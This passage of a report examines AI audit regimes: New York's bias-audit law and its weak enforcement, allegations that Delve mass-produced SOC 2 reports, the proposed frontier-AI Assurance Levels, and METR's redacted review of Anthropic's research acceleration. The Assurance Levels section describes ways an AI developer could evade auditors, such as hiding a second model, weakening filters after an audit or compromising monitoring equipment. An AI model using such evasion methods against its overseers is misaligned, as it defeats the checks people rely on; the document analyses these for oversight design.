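The department checked 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, the firm behind the identical HireVue results, so DCI has an interest in how strictly the city interprets the law.

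The 17 problems were only potential violations, and the law is vague enough that the department might successfully dispute some of them. Still, 17 is far more than the one problem the department found in the same documents. DLA Piper explains that the department had not used its own formal workbook for such checks or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

The sample is a bigger concern than the count. Researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had identified the 32 companies because they had published audits, so checking those companies can reveal a bad audit but not an employer that uses a covered tool and publishes nothing.

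The department relied on complaints to find such employers, but the complaints system did not work. The Comptroller's staff phoned 311, the city's information line, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. On one call, 311 told the caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

Better call handling would help only a little. Applicants can complain about a tool only if they know about it, and they usually know because the employer sent a notice. An employer that ignores the whole law sends no notices, so the worst violations are probably the least likely to produce complaints.

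### The city's reply

Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then ran the department, had already told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga described an "education-first approach" and said the department had not received a significant number of complaints.

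The lack of resources is a fair excuse, since the council had given a consumer-protection agency a technical job it had never done before. But a low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most test calls are misrouted.

The department replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and again cited limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of audits and more use of the technology office. It also agreed to check whether companies renewed their audits each year.

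But the department declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, although it might review some. The accepted recommendations should therefore improve how the department handles the cases that reach it, but employers that publish nothing could remain largely undetected.

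### Enforcement under a new commissioner

Sam Levine, who had led the FTC's consumer-protection bureau under Lina Khan, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, says that Levine has more money and staff than before and a new division for research and data analysis. The firm lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy, set out in a speech shortly before a council hearing in October 2026, emphasises enforcing existing laws.

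None of this amounts to a case under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote, and no penalty seems to have become public by early December 2026. In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, Cunningham and Witt (2026) sensibly warn employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk, since the department could quickly tighten its reviews by adopting the Comptroller's recommendations. Even so, a buyer assessing a vendor's audit from 2023 to 2025 should assume that no regulator had examined it closely.

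### The case for the law

Researchers know most of what they do about these audits because Local Law 144 requires companies to publish them. HireVue made readers accept a legal agreement before they could see its 2020 audit, but anyone can copy the selection rates published under the law into a spreadsheet. Gerchick and colleagues did this for 116 audits and showed that companies had used random scores and posted identical results.

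More than half of the audits disclosed under the law included an impact ratio below 0.8, which a vendor would be unlikely to advertise voluntarily. A rejected applicant's lawyer can now see such a ratio without suing first. A low ratio does not prove discrimination, but it may be a good reason to ask for more data.

The required calculations are also cheap and easy to understand. Requiring evidence of how well each tool predicts job performance would make the audits more useful, but they would take longer and many small employers could not afford them.

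These benefits depend on employers publishing their audits. Currently, an employer that commissions an honest audit and posts a ratio of 0.7 exposes itself to criticism that a competitor can avoid by deciding the law does not apply to it. Competent enforcement would reduce the competitor's advantage. A public register of audits, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would also reduce it if employers had to file an audit before they started using a tool. A register would also stop companies from quietly replacing old results.

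Other states have adopted only parts of the law. Connecticut's new act, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about automated tools but does not require audits, Cunningham and Witt explain. However, courts there may consider whether a company tested for bias when they hear a discrimination case. That gives employers a reason to buy audits and the other side a reason to examine them closely, which has rarely happened in New York. Illinois went further by making it a civil-rights violation, as of January 2026, to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited the software.

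### Who answers for the audit

Local Law 144 puts all its duties on employers and employment agencies. Guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states that the vendor "is not responsible for a bias audit of the tool". Yet the vendor often chooses the auditor, supplies the pooled data and advertises the result, while the employer pays the penalty if the audit is worthless.

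The city's general consumer-protection law probably does not fill this gap. As WilmerHale describes it, that law bans deceptive practices in the sale of consumer goods and services, and software for screening job applicants is not obviously a consumer good or service. An employer misled by an audit would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or hope that the FTC acts.

There is a good argument for making vendors share the responsibility. One vendor may supply hundreds of employers, so a regulator could correct a bad audit once instead of pursuing each customer. The vendor also knows what a customer can't easily find out, such as how much of the pooled data came from each employer and whether the tool has changed since the audit.

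Vendors can reasonably object that they do not control how customers use their products. Customers choose the pass mark, which can change the impact ratio a great deal, as in the Aon example. This is a reason to divide responsibility between vendor and employer rather than leave it all with the employer. The vendor could be responsible for the data, the version of the tool and the accuracy of its advertising, and the employer for its pass mark and the results among its applicants. Colorado's revised act already places duties on both developers and users, though it does not require a yearly bias audit like New York's.

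## Delve and the sale of compliance certificates

Outsiders found random scores and duplicate results in New York's bias audits because employers had to publish the audits. But companies that buy software usually ask for a report or certificate about how the vendor runs its business, and few people see those documents. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve, a start-up that sold AI-automated compliance, of mass-producing them. Delve denies this. As of early December 2026, no court or agency appears to have made a finding.

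### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and CE marking

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on an organisation's controls, which are the measures it takes to protect its systems and its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for these reports. Every report covers security, and a company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether its system processes data completely and correctly). In a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

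Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every point in the AICPA's guidance, as long as they materially meet the criteria. Two sound reports can therefore describe quite different controls.

If the vendor of Tamarind, the invented résumé screener, has a clean SOC 2 report, an employer has some evidence that applicants' data are safe but none that Tamarind treats women fairly. Even if the report covers processing integrity, it doesn't help much, since Tamarind could process every résumé exactly as its designers intended and still mark women down for career gaps.

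ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, and check that it follows them. The standard sets no maximum error rate and no minimum impact ratio, so two certified vendors could sell hiring tools with impact ratios of 0.95 and 0.6. A vendor with these procedures is probably more likely to notice a ratio of 0.6, but a buyer can't tell from the certificate whether it did. A company can also limit its certificate to one product or department.

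CE marking does concern a particular product. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit are both high-risk uses for which the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its own quality-management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. It must repeat the assessment after any substantial change to the system.

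An outside body must assess some systems, such as biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied the relevant EU standards. Other EU laws also require an outside assessment for some products, such as certain medical devices. But a CE mark on Tamarind would mean only that its vendor had declared it compliant. The declaration still has some value, because regulators can demand the documentation and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

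These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, they agreed to move the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A vendor that calls its hiring tool "EU AI Act certified" today is therefore advertising a status that does not exist yet. Even after December 2027, the Act will not require an outside body to certify such a tool.

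### From evidence to buyer

A company that wants a SOC 2 report gathers evidence, such as training records, screenshots of laptop settings and lists of who can open which database. Many companies use a compliance platform, software that suggests controls, collects the evidence and shows what is missing. An auditor then tests samples of the evidence and writes an opinion, and the company shows the report to its customers.

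Auditors also need oversight. According to SOC2Auditors, an anonymous website, a firm needs a state accounting licence to issue SOC 2 reports and must be enrolled in peer review, in which other accountants inspect its work. National accreditation bodies assess firms that issue ISO certificates, but a firm can sell these certificates without accreditation, so buyers need to check whether it is accredited.

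An auditor can lose independence in several ways. The company being audited chooses what evidence the auditor sees. The platform may recommend the auditor, which gives it influence over the audit. If a platform sends an audit firm 200 customers a year at $2,000 each, the firm earns $400,000 from those referrals and knows that the platform could send next year's customers to a less strict firm.

The platform may also help write the report. It can reasonably help a company describe its own systems, but if it writes the auditor's conclusions, the buyer no longer has an independent opinion. Some buyers never read the report, so they don't notice a bad one.

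### What Delve sold

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. The company joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In its listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for business software, Delve promises AI agents that tailor compliance work to each company. It says it supports frameworks including SOC 2, several privacy and security standards, and "emerging standards for AI like ISO 42001 and NIST AI RMF".

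The last of these is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the laboratory that tested IntelliVision's algorithms. The framework is voluntary guidance. A vendor can help a company follow it, but NIST does not certify anyone against it.

### The allegations

On 18 March 2026 a pseudonymous customer, DeepDelver (2026), accused Delve of "fake compliance as a service" in *Delve*, a long post on the newsletter site Substack. The post draws on the customer's own experience, notes from other customers, and a spreadsheet that had become publicly accessible in December 2025. The spreadsheet linked to hundreds of draft audit reports.

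DeepDelver found 494 SOC 2 reports in the leaked files. All but one contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices, and nearly all had the same grammatical mistakes. DeepDelver argues that Delve generated the reports from a template, including the parts that an auditor must write.

| Part of a SOC 2 report | Who should write it | Who wrote it, according to DeepDelver |
|---|---|---|
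| Opinion | The auditor | Delve |
| Management's assertion that the report is accurate | The company, usually from a template | The company, from a template |
| Description of the system | The company | Delve, apart from a few paragraphs and diagrams |
| List of controls | The company, often with advice | Delve |
| Tests and their results | The auditor | Delve |

Some drafts still had blanks where the customer was supposed to describe its business, yet already contained the auditor's tests and a favourable conclusion. If this is right, somebody wrote the conclusion before the auditor could have known what the customer's business was.

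The test results are more revealing than the shared wording. All 259 Type II reports recorded that the audited company had no security incidents, made no significant changes to key staff and lost no customers during the audit period. If each company independently had a 90 percent chance of losing no customers in that time, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.9²⁵⁹, or about 1 in 700 billion. With a 99 percent chance each, it would be about 7 percent. Including the staff changes and incidents would make the probability lower still.

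DeepDelver also alleges that Delve gave customers fabricated evidence to accept, including ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place and a standard list of ten risks. Delve allegedly marked security training and device checks as complete when some of the writer's colleagues had not done them. The writer's company was also at fault, because it adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and stayed silent when Delve's software gave a potential customer false answers about the company's security.

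DeepDelver also claims that auditors approved the drafts without checking them. More than 99 percent of Delve's recent customers allegedly used one of two related audit firms. DeepDelver compared drafts with finished reports and found that the auditor had added only a digital signature. This is the most serious allegation, but it has less published support than the one about copied text, because DeepDelver illustrates the comparison with two companies and asserts that the rest are the same. An auditor might have tested everything, found no problems and left any single draft unchanged, but it is much harder to believe that this happened 259 times with the same results.

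The anonymous accuser was an unhappy customer and may have undisclosed interests. But the case does not depend much on the accuser's honesty, because the post links to the leaked files and anyone can repeat the text searches.

### Delve's replies

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, published on 20 March, states that the company does not issue compliance reports. It says that Delve gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft for customers to edit, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Customers can choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network. The response also says that the ready-made minutes and policies are templates that customers must review and correct, and that reports overlap because most platforms use a fixed set of controls.

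The last point is partly right. A busy auditor may reuse a sentence, and standard controls explain why two reports both list daily backups. But they do not explain why the reports recorded no staff changes at any company. Delve also says that it uses templates "provided by auditors". If those templates included the conclusions, more of the responsibility would fall on the auditors, but a buyer would still have received an opinion written before the audit.

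The two sides also disagree about how much Delve automated. DeepDelver counted 14 integrations that collected data automatically and described more than 100 others as forms for uploading screenshots. Delve says it has over 120 automated integrations and subservices.

Delve then offered its customers free new audits, free penetration tests (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses) and formal letters from auditors. In announcing this, Delve promised them an "AICPA-accredited" auditor, although the AICPA is a professional association and does not license firms to issue SOC 2 reports.

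The company's tone changed in early April. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and stopping "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". These are large changes for a company that sells automated compliance. They suggest it saw real problems in how it worked with auditors, though they are not an admission that it faked anything.

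Kaushik also described the affair as a crime against Delve, saying that an attacker had bought its service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it for a "coordinated smear campaign". In December, Kaushik had told customers that human error had made the document public, according to an email that DeepDelver reproduces. Both accounts could be true, since someone may have deliberately copied a file that Delve had exposed by mistake.

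A theft, if there was one, bears on the accuser's motives and perhaps legal position, but it does not make the documents false. Kaushik identifies the allegedly stolen file as Delve's own audit-tracking spreadsheet, which supports its authenticity. Kaushik's complaint about cherry-picked screenshots does not explain why a search matched 493 of 494 reports. Delve could answer that result by publishing, with customers' permission, finished reports from the same period that contain different auditor findings.

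### Y Combinator and the courts

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory in early April. The Tech reports that Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Villpress' *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* (2026) reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed the break. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post by another compliance vendor, quotes a reported internal message in which Tan said more bluntly, "We have asked Delve to leave YC," and then discussed trust between founders.

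A buyer can learn little about the audits from this. Delve was also accused of selling another Y Combinator company's open-source software as its own work. Delve says that the licence allowed commercial use and that it had significantly rebuilt the software. Tan's reported words would fit that dispute at least as well as the one about SOC 2 reports.

Delve has also been sued. Mercor, a start-up that provides training data to AI companies, suffered a data breach through an attack on LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Several people whose data Mercor held then sued. One suit names Delve as well as Mercor, because LiteLLM's developer had obtained its compliance certification through Delve. Other suits do not name Delve, including one described by Compliance Hub that was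 filed on 1 April against Mercor alone.

The complaint against Delve refers to a "whistleblower" who exposed misconduct there, so it seems to rely at least partly on the anonymous allegations. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that Delve caused their losses, since a company can pass a rigorous audit and still fall victim to an attack.

### The AI certificates

The evidence against Delve concerns security reports. DeepDelver analysed 575 leaked files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports and 81 were forms for ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. None was an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

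DeepDelver says that Delve's platform did not cover ISO/IEC 42001 and that Delve sent customers seeking that certification to outside consultants, who did the work by hand. If so, the template that allegedly produced the SOC 2 reports was not used for the AI certificates. Those certificates may have been sound, and nobody has published evidence that they were not.

The AWS listing would then have the smaller problem of describing a different service from the one provided. It advertised AI-powered automation and named ISO/IEC 42001 among the supported frameworks, so a customer would reasonably expect software to do much of the work, rather than a referral to a consultant, though the referral may be the better service.

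### What the documents themselves revealed

A careful buyer could have found several faults in a single report, if DeepDelver describes them accurately:

- Management's assertion named all five SOC 2 categories, but the auditor had tested only security.
- One control was that the company held insurance against cyberattacks. The auditor wrote that nobody could test it because there had been no incidents. An auditor can test it by asking to see the policy.
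- The report described daily checks on every laptop and independent board members, which would be surprising at a start-up with six employees.
- At least one draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number inside.

Delve hosted public "trust pages" that listed its customers' security measures. DeepDelver says customers could publish a full list before doing any compliance work. Of 322 pages for companies with only a SOC 2 programme, 321 listed the same 51 controls.

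Most buyers could not see the strongest evidence, because no single report looks copied. A bank with 40 suppliers might have held several of these reports and could have compared them, but a small firm with one supplier could not, because it had only one report and SOC 2 reports are normally too confidential to borrow. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises buyers to interpret such reports rather than just collect them, and warns that liability may fall on organisations that relied on flawed ones. The advice is sensible, but a small buyer following it would have to catch problems that a licensed auditor allegedly missed.

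A bad report also does not show that the company it covers is insecure. Scape, a Delve customer, said in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls "exist and operate independently of Delve". This may well be true, but Scape's customers would need a new audit to know.

### What the accountants' institute has done

In February 2026, a month before the allegations, the AICPA's magazine warned that promises of "fast and easy" audits threatened the credibility of SOC reports. In May the institute told peer reviewers what to look for. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a firm's engagements do not meet professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical. The article does not mention Delve.

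Reviewers had a problem similar to the small buyer's, because one SOC 2 file is often not enough. The institute now suggests that they compare several, often about five, when the risk seems high. If half of a firm's reports are copies, five chosen at random will include at least two copies about 81 percent of the time. If only a tenth are copies, the chance drops to about 8 percent. The method should therefore catch a firm that copies routinely, but it will usually miss one that copies occasionally.

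The AICPA has also planned since 1 June to contact the people who lead peer reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and give them early guidance. A firm that fails its review may have to improve its procedures or let an outsider review its completed audits.

These steps are well aimed but slow. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) states that enrolled firms have a review every three years. A firm that began copying 250 reports a year just after a review could issue about 750 before the next one. Peer review also does not cover the platforms that send accounting firms customers and draft their paperwork.

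Buyers can look up an audit firm's peer-review record before relying on its report. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026) compiles 24,041 peer-review records and identifies 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, a competitor of Delve, but the records come from the AICPA. A clean result from before May 2026 deserves some caution because the reviewer may have read only one SOC 2 file.

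The institute is also revising the SOC 2 criteria, with comments due by mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an audit*. KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI. That could make an honest report more useful to buyers of AI products, but better criteria will not help if the auditor does no testing.

It is unclear whether any accreditation body has acted over the ISO certificates that Delve's customers obtained. Such a body can suspend or withdraw a certifier's accreditation, but it has no comparable power over a certifier that never sought it.

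## Proposals for independent AI auditors

The accountants who signed reports for Delve's customers were supposed to be licensed, and New York requires its bias auditors to be independent, but neither rule guaranteed a thorough audit. Newer proposals try to improve on these rules. Most concern developers of the most advanced AI, whose claims can be even harder to check than a hiring vendor's.

### AI Assurance Levels

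*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Some of its more than 40 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so could gain from more demand for audits.

The main concern in these proposals is an audit that is right about what it examined but misleading about the company. HireVue's audit had this problem because the auditor studied a single use case. An AI developer might protect its public chatbot well while its own staff use a more capable version with fewer safeguards. It might also weaken a filter the week after the auditors leave.

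Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for each audit. The level describes how much confidence the audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could provide high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time | Access | Rough cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus a little internal information about it | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
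| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view inside key systems, safety documents, decision records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

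The last two dates assumed that large investments would begin soon.

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot write working attack code and that managers released it only after it passed the company's own tests.

An AAL-1 auditor might spend three weeks running its own tests on a company's model. It would catch a model that readily writes attack code, or a filter that plainly fails, but it could miss an ability that only skilled prompting brings out. It also relies on what the company tells it about most other things, so it would probably not learn that managers had ignored a failed test.

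At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads the release records and interviews staff in several departments. It also confirms that the model it tested is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness, cherry-picked results and a skipped release check. The auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it, so a company determined to hide a second model could probably do so.

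AAL-3 auditors stay for years and track how the company uses its computing power, so a large secret training run would show up as unexplained computing use. They should detect most concealment, but they could still be fooled if the company compromised the monitoring equipment or if several parties colluded.

AAL-4 audits are for people who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need them to verify an agreement on AI safety. Several teams would work independently, test hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The company should be able to deceive the auditors only by using an evasion method that nobody had thought of or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

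The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Both would improve on many audits sold today, but neither is designed to catch fraud. If Delve did supply invented board minutes, as its accuser alleges, an AAL-1 auditor might well have accepted them, while an AAL-2 auditor might have rejected them after interviewing a board member.

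Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when something important changes, such as the model or its safety settings. This clearly improves on New York's yearly audits, which can remain valid through several versions of a product.

Developers have reason to fear giving auditors deep access, since an auditor could leak a model or trade secrets. To reduce this risk, auditors could work on the company's premises or use a secure computing environment in which they can't copy the model and the developer can't see their tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, though by early 2026 only on small systems that were not in public use.

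### Who would pay the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want auditors' fees not to depend on their findings, but accept that an auditor may still fear losing the next contract or access to the next model. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, staff to wait before moving between auditor and developer, and audit firms not to rely heavily on one client.

Other professions often treat 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees as the limit for one client. Specialist AI auditors would find this limit difficult to meet because there are so few frontier developers. A firm that earned all its income equally from six developers would get about 17 percent from each.

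The plan requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor only at AAL-3 and above, and nobody can yet provide an AAL-3 audit. At the two levels the paper recommends for now, the company could still choose and pay its auditor, which is the main weakness of existing audits.

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, including payment by insurers, a pool of money run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. They do not choose one, because there is little evidence about which works, but they want progress by the end of 2026.

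Some proponents of independent AI auditors think insurers deserve particular attention, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. However, that loss is capped at the policy limit. If a policy covers $100 million, the insurer has little reason to pay for an audit that could tell whether an accident would cost $200 million or $2 billion. A pool run by a regulator would not have this problem, but it would need a competent regulator, which New York's bias-audit law has mostly lacked.

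### The UK's plan to certify auditors

The British government has concentrated on the quality of auditors, though it also wants the industry to grow. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. The government considered certifying auditors, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them, and decided to start by certifying auditors.

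It had two main objections to certifying processes. First, certification is slow and expensive, which would deter small firms. One well-known cybersecurity scheme takes an average of six months to a year. Second, experts have not settled on the best ways to check AI, so an official certificate could suggest agreement that does not exist and make the method harder to change. This concern is sensible, because an early certificate for bias audits might have endorsed the use of the 0.8 threshold on matched résumés, as in Whippy's test.

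Accrediting assurance firms was difficult because their services vary so much that few general requirements would fit them all, and because there were not many suitable standards to accredit them against. The plan did not include certifying AI products.

The government's case for action is sound, but one of its figures is weak. It cites the World Privacy Forum's figure of 38 percent as a sign that many assurance tools could cause harm, even though that figure includes tools that merely mentioned a disputed method.

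Training should reduce honest mistakes, such as using random scores in a bias audit. It does less about incentives, because a well-trained auditor can still worry about losing a client. A professional body with the power to expel members could help, since auditors would then risk losing their membership if they signed a bad report. But the government thought it was too early to set up a regulated body, and asked a consortium to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills auditors need, and a study of what information they need from the companies they audit.

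By June 2026, BCS, the professional body for computing, was leading the consortium's work on professional standards, and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, was leading an industry advisory group, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. The government had also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. Separately, UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. None of these efforts has yet produced a professional qualification that buyers could look for when choosing an AI auditor.

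### The White House accord

In the United States, AI companies have agreed to hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. On 29 September 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that the commitments are voluntary and that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

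On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The auditors are therefore due to start a month before the standards exist. This could be useful if they spend the month learning how the company works. But the commitments made public so far leave most of the important terms open:

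- **Scope:** an auditor could examine one model or the whole company, including the models that only its staff use.
- **Access:** it could test a model from outside, as a customer would, or see internal data and interview staff.
- **Publication:** the company might be able to edit the findings or keep them private.
- **Independence:** it is unclear who may pay the auditor, and whether it may also sell the company other services.

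As things stand, a company could apparently meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to spend three weeks on one model and report only to management. It could then truthfully say that it had an independent auditor. If it said the auditor had cleared all its models, the FTC could treat that like any other unsupported claim.

Anthropic has published its own criteria for evaluators, who should have relevant expertise, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it. Its evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Accenture, a large consulting firm. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting, but it is unclear whether the accord will require one.

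### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims before, on weaker terms. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but did not, and it redacted nothing.

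The next project went much further. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did the work of about two and a half full-time people, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and workspace.

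The staff wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets this threshold if progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project.

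In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR could also read and which was less certain. The private estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

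In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low. But it found that the report had understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement, and "not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair summary of Anthropic's best guess. Anthropic's fault was giving the public a firmer answer than it had reached internally. Even an expert could not have discovered this from the public report, so it is good evidence for giving auditors access to internal documents.

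On 5 November, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than the progress it had observed. Anthropic had already warned that it might soon meet the threshold, so METR's findings may not have been the reason for the statement.

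### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

This reason is plausible, because details of how a leading company uses AI to speed up its research would help its rivals do the same, which could increase the risk METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

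Readers also can't check much of the conclusion. The main public evidence is an index of test scores, which METR estimates has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Someone who saw only these numbers could reasonably believe the acceleration was modest. To accept "about twice", readers must partly trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

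METR's terms allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. HireVue's audit came with no such list. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report, and suggested that Congress should see the full version. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AAL-3, where an oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. This would let someone other than the company decide whether a redaction was justified.

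*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them.

The reviews partly address this criticism. METR twice published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, which suggests that its social ties did not silence it, although nobody can know what a more distant reviewer would have written. The concern about authority remains, because METR had access only at Anthropic's invitation and Anthropic decided what it could publish.

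### Objections to mandatory audits

Laws could require audits like these instead of letting companies choose whether to invite auditors. One objection is that a $300,000 AAL-1 audit, though trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, might lead a start-up to abandon a product. Brundage and colleagues reply that stricter audits should apply only where the risks justify them, but concede that any threshold will include some companies it should not.

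Skilled staff may be scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI at specialist organisations. That would be enough for a modest programme. METR's project took about 28 person-weeks, so repeating it every quarter at six companies would need around 14 full-time people. But METR examined one question about one company's research, and auditing everything that could go wrong would take many more people.

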